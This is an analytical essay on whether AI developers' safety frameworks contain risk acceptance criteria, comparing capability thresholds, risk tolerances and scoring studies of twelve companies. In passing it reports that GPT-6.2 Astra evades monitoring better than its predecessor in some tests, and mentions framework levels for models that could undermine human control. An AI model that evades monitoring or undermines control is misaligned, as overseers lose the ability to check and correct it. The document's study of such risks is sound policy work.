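A proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comes closer to an acceptance criterion. As quoted in 24.kg's *OpenAI призывает принять единый стандарт безопасности в сфере ИИ*, he wants developers to agree in advance on a capability limit and on how well they must be able to understand and monitor AI behaviour before any of them exceeds it. If all the leading developers accepted the limit, the proposal would also address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

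OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported shared limits soon afterwards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they said the September halt had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and basing the first condition on how reliably people can monitor a model.

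Perplexity alone would be a poor basis for a binding limit. According to InfoCom, Pachocki concedes that companies can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more dangerous without moving it closer to the limit. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

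The condition on monitoring is more promising because it concerns a safeguard that companies already depend on. It would also be hard to meet, because GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. OpenAI has not yet proposed a sufficient level of monitoring.

OpenAI failed to publish its Critical standard for cyber offence before a model reached that level, but it still has some time to do so for biology. The GPT-6.2 system card rates the model High in biology and describes early preparations for a Critical model, including four detailed scenarios to guide the choice of safeguards.

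## Whether capability thresholds count as acceptance criteria

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks to decide which safeguards a model needs. None of them has published a figure for how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. Researchers disagree about whether such frameworks contain acceptance criteria, partly because they disagree about the term and partly because they disagree about what a threshold can determine after a model has crossed it.

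### Thresholds as conditions for going ahead

Koessler and colleagues define acceptance criteria broadly, as the conditions under which an organisation finds a risk acceptable. Examples include a limit on likelihood and severity, and the consent of the people at risk. They class capability thresholds as a separate kind of criterion, under which a developer may go ahead if its model is below the threshold, or above it with adequate safeguards.

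On this definition, a criterion need not refer to harm. A sign that bans lorries over ten tonnes from a bridge works similarly. Drivers compare their lorry's weight with the limit and cross or turn round, without estimating the chance that the bridge will collapse.

Koessler and colleagues do not extend this to compute thresholds, such as the AI Act's limit of 10^25 calculations during training, because computing power is too poor a proxy for risk to be used to decide whether a model may go ahead. They would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. Yet a company could promise never to release a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and that would be a clear rule. If that rule does not qualify as an acceptance criterion, then a criterion must both be clear and measure something reasonably closely connected to harm.

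The EU Code of Practice implicitly treats capability tiers as acceptance criteria, since it allows *other* acceptance criteria for some risks if tiers are unsuitable. But a list of tiers alone would not satisfy the Code, which also requires developers to explain and justify how they use them.

The Future of Life Institute applied this reading to Anthropic in November 2025, when it compared several companies' frameworks with the Code. It described Anthropic's thresholds as "a qualitative boundary of acceptable risks", meaning the most risk Anthropic considered acceptable to manage with its existing safeguards.

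That boundary moves when the safeguards change. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, the lower weapons threshold determined which safeguards it used, but did not show that the remaining risk was acceptable. For a model past the higher weapons threshold, the policy called for ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet defined, so its staff would have known only that the existing safeguards were not enough.

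The institute's result is also partly due to how it summarised the Code. Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers and a separate account of how the developer decides what is acceptable, but the institute summarised it as requiring measurable "thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute listed the same Anthropic thresholds twice, as the company's risk tolerance and as the indicators that put this tolerance into practice. Anyone who distinguished the tolerance from the indicators would have left the first entry blank, or at least made it much shorter.

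### Thresholds as indicators of risk

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) do distinguish capability thresholds from acceptance criteria. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. They start from a "risk tolerance", a level of risk that a company commits not to exceed. Preferably, it combines a probability with an amount of harm, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given economic loss. If the harm is hard to quantify, the company can describe a scenario in words and put a number only on its probability. Their example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

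In this scheme, a capability threshold applies to a "key risk indicator", a measurable sign of the size of the risk. The company also needs an indicator of how well its safeguards work, and it uses its risk model to determine how good they must be. In an invented example, an AI model that scores 60% on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, needs a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Without the 1% limit, the company would still have a rule linking Cybench scores to security, but nobody could check whether that level of security was enough.

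The bridge's ten-tonne limit has the same problem if the council copied it from a neighbouring bridge. Drivers can still obey the limit, but an engineer can't judge whether it should be eight or twelve tonnes without knowing how strong the bridge is and what chance of collapse the council will accept.

Koessler and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Campos and colleagues found in February 2025 that no developer had explicitly set a tolerance. These findings are nearly the same, because a tolerance in the later paper is roughly a "risk threshold" in the earlier one. Koessler and colleagues treat a risk threshold as only one of several kinds of acceptance criterion, but they note that usage also varies outside AI and that some authors treat the two terms as equivalent. Whether a claim that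 AI companies had no acceptance criteria is true can therefore depend on how the author defines the term.

A company could state a numerical tolerance and still set it too high. A tolerance of 10% per year for an attack on critical infrastructure would allow about a 65% chance of at least one attack within ten years, if the years are independent. Few people would accept that, but they could see the figure and object to it. Campos and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot work out what it is. The risk can then rise with each new model without the company clearly breaking any commitment.

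### Models above the threshold

The more substantial disagreement concerns models that have crossed a threshold. A company may go ahead with a model below the threshold without meeting any further criterion. Once a model crosses it, the company must have adequate safeguards, and it needs another criterion to judge their adequacy because the threshold doesn't provide one.

This gap rarely mattered in 2023, when nearly all models were far below the thresholds, but it mattered a great deal for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had no higher cyber level to check the model against, so it had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. Capability thresholds therefore worked better as acceptance criteria when models were weak.

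Both sides can cite Ziosi and colleagues. They write that developers most often put acceptance criteria into practice through capability thresholds, which treats the thresholds as a kind of acceptance criterion. But they also object that capabilities are only a proxy for risk and that thresholds often leave out the threat landscape.

A company can meet part of this objection with a go-ahead rule that allows only restricted access to a model above a capability threshold. Similarly, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply a model's expected harm by a factor that depends on how people can access it. They set the factor at 1 for public access through the developer's servers. It is lower if the developer restricts access, and it can be higher if anyone can download the model, since users can then remove the safeguards.

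Changes in the number of attackers are harder to deal with. If three new terrorist groups start looking for help with pathogens, the risk rises even though the model and its safeguards have not changed. A company would have to watch for such changes and revise its rule. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on whether the company tracks risk factors outside its models, and ten got 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, because it also considers information from sources other than model testing. Meta got 25% for recognising that misuse may become cheaper over time.

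### What twelve frameworks contained in 2025

Stelling and colleagues derived all 65 of their criteria from the scheme by Campos and colleagues, and the two papers share several authors. The Stelling study is good evidence of how far companies were from that scheme, but it isn't independent support for the scheme.

The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance. A company gets 0% on a criterion its framework doesn't mention, 10% on one it barely acknowledges, and 50% on one it addresses with a structured approach that has important gaps. Promises that a company "may consider" something score lower than firm ones. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

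The median score for analysing and evaluating risks was 17%. Within that area, Meta scored highest on setting a tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None of the twelve companies combined severity with probability in its tolerance. OpenAI, for example, had defined severe harm in numbers but had not defined what probability of such harm it would accept. No company documented a process for setting its tolerance.

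Despite these low scores, the companies did better on one criterion, describing a tolerance in words. Eight of the twelve scored at least 25% on it, and Meta scored 75% because it listed catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent for each kind of risk. Meta's total for setting a tolerance was much lower because it scored little or nothing for probabilities and process. Meta would probably get more credit under the Code, which accepts qualitative estimates. But a list of outcomes to prevent does not set a limit, because any release of a powerful model leaves some chance of a catastrophe, and Meta did not specify how large a chance it would accept.

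METR applied a more lenient test to the same companies in December 2025, recording only whether each framework contained a given element. The table shows its findings alongside the scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Condition for halting release | Score for analysing and evaluating risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 28% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 27% |
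| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | 14% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 13% |
| Nvidia | No | No | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | 7% |
| Cohere | No | No | 5% |

Eight of the twelve developers had both a capability threshold and a condition for halting release, which roughly meets the broad definition of acceptance criteria. None met the strict definition, which requires a stated probability and severity. Eight is a generous count because it includes xAI, which wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

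Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and did not grade the companies against the Code, so a company could meet the Code's rule on risk estimates by describing risk only in words and still do badly in the study. A company could also do well in the study with a poorly chosen threshold, because the researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not its quality.

They also graded 2025 versions, including the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy, so the scores are not direct evidence about the frameworks of 2023 and 2024 or about Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. G42 came third overall but only sixth for analysing and evaluating risk, so this connection probably did not distort the relevant results.

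### Google DeepMind's "explicit risk acceptance criteria"

The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, included levels for misalignment, which concerned models whose reasoning might help them undermine human control. The company described these levels as exploratory and illustrative, and wrote that it therefore did "not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria", as quoted by Stelling and colleagues.

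The wording suggests that Google DeepMind sees capability levels and acceptance criteria as separate things that a company may or may not link. That is closer to Campos and colleagues' view than to Koessler and colleagues'.

Google DeepMind also implied that its other levels had explicit criteria when it made an exception for misalignment. The most likely such criterion, which METR quotes, applied to the levels for misuse and AI research. The company would consider its safeguards adequate if evidence suggested that the increase in the likelihood of severe harm "has been reduced to an acceptable level".

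This has the form of an acceptance criterion, since the company has to compare the remaining risk with a limit before it releases the model. It also refers to both likelihood and severity, but it does not define "acceptable". If the operator of a chemical plant set its limit at "an acceptable chance of killing a neighbour", its engineers would have nothing to compare their estimate with. Stelling and colleagues gave the company only 10% for setting out a risk tolerance in words, partly because it had not defined "severe harm".

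Google DeepMind's cyber level includes expected harm in its threshold, unlike OpenAI's High level. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore be at OpenAI's High level and still below Google DeepMind's. But Google DeepMind's level also marks only the point at which extra safeguards become necessary, and does not limit the harm that may remain after they are applied.

Google DeepMind may have had more precise limits that it did not publish, and one sentence about misalignment is weak evidence about the rest of its framework. Admitting that gap was also more useful than setting an arbitrary number, like xAI's limit on dishonesty, would have been. However, Google has signed the Code, so it has to explain how it uses its tiers for loss of control to decide whether the risk is acceptable, even if it calls them provisional.

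### The frameworks published before 2025

Between three and five companies appear to have published frameworks before 2025. The first edition of METR's survey, in August 2024, covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR (2025) added nine companies in March 2025. Seven of those appear to have published their first frameworks around the time of the French summit in February 2025. The other two, Naver and Magic, which builds coding models, probably published theirs in 2024. METR's *Published company policies* lists two editions of Anthropic's policy from before 2025, dated September 2023 and October 2024.

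The table compares each framework with a weak and a strong standard. The weak standard requires a capability threshold and a rule for using it to decide whether the company may go ahead. The strong standard requires the framework to state, in numbers or words, how much risk may remain, justify that level and keep a margin below it. The entries for Magic and Naver rely on what METR and SaferAI found in 2025.

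| Framework | Weak standard | Strong standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Met; pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Not met; a sixfold compute buffer, but no stated level of risk |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Met; release only if risk after safeguards is Medium or lower | Not met; a level in words, but no likelihood of harm or measured margin |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Partly met; a response plan that may include a pause | Not met; no stated level of risk, and a buffer of unspecified size |
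| Anthropic, October 2024 | Met; interim measures or stronger steps if safeguards are not ready | Not met; no stated level of risk, and models "sufficiently" far below thresholds |
| Magic | Partly met; a condition for halting development but none for halting release | Not met; a partly numerical definition of severe harm, but no probability |
| Naver | Not met; a condition for halting release but no capability threshold | Not met; no severity combined with probability |

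OpenAI came closest to the strong standard because its release rule applied to the risk after safeguards. It called its levels "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues reject that label because OpenAI described the levels by what a model could do rather than by the likelihood and severity of harm. Anthropic's 2023 policy had the clearest margin, but that margin was a compute buffer, which doesn't set how effective safeguards have to be.

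Magic called its capability levels illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests before releasing frontier coding models. Naver is hard to classify under the weak standard. An acceptance criterion doesn't need a capability threshold; the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, for example, has none. Naver's condition for halting release might therefore count as a criterion under the broad definition, even though the company fails a test that requires a threshold.

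Google promised in its 2018 AI principles, which are not a safety framework, that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues consider this a risk threshold, "albeit a very vague one".

#### Whether "most" is right

By the weak standard, Anthropic and OpenAI had acceptance criteria, Google DeepMind and Magic partly did, and Naver did not. The claim that most early frameworks lacked such criteria is therefore wrong if only the three larger companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are counted. If all five are counted, the claim holds only if partial cases are treated as failures, because three of the five then fall short.

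By the strong standard, "most" is an understatement, because none of the companies met it.

"Most" is accurate under an intermediate standard that requires a written limit on the risk remaining after safeguards, but no justification for the limit and no margin. Only OpenAI met this standard, so two companies out of three, or four out of five, lacked such a limit.

### Judging early frameworks by a later rule

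These frameworks predate the Code, so they could not have breached it, but they could still have lacked something it later required. Many cars in the 1950s similarly lacked seat belts before the law required them.

It is fairer to judge the companies by the guidance they had when they wrote each document. Anthropic published its first policy a month before the British government recommended acceptance criteria for AI, and OpenAI published its framework several weeks after that recommendation. Google DeepMind published its framework in the same month as the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's second policy came five months after those commitments and four months after Koessler and colleagues recommended risk thresholds. The defence that the companies lacked guidance is therefore strongest for Anthropic's first policy and weakest for its second.

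Even the second policy followed part of that advice, because Koessler and colleagues also wanted companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds.

The early frameworks also used the idea of acceptable risk. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by Koessler and colleagues, referred to improvements that would increase risk "past an unacceptable threshold". The question of how much risk Anthropic considered unacceptable therefore arises from the policy's own wording.

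A better defence is that nobody knew how to set a sound limit. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common minimum thresholds for the leading companies. For biology, they found too little evidence to support a number. For cyber offence, they produced only illustrative calculations, which started from an estimate that cybercrime causes $100 billion to $1 trillion in damage a year. It would be unreasonable to fault a company for not publishing a reliable figure three years earlier.

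But a company could have met the strong standard without putting a number on the risk. Anthropic might have written in 2023 that it would release a model only if specialists thought the model gave a novice no more than a slight chance of making a pathogen. It could have justified this limit by the number of people a pathogen might kill, and kept a margin by holding the model back if even one of five specialists disagreed. The rule would have been crude and the specialists could have been wrong, but Anthropic's staff would have known how much risk the company accepted and what to do when the evidence was unclear.

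Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve companies on every criterion. It would get 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. The lower figure probably reflects scientific difficulty as well as reluctance, because companies can copy governance from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. However, companies also scored almost nothing for seeking outside advice on how much risk to accept, or for explaining why their tolerance differed from the norm in other industries, and neither requires new science.
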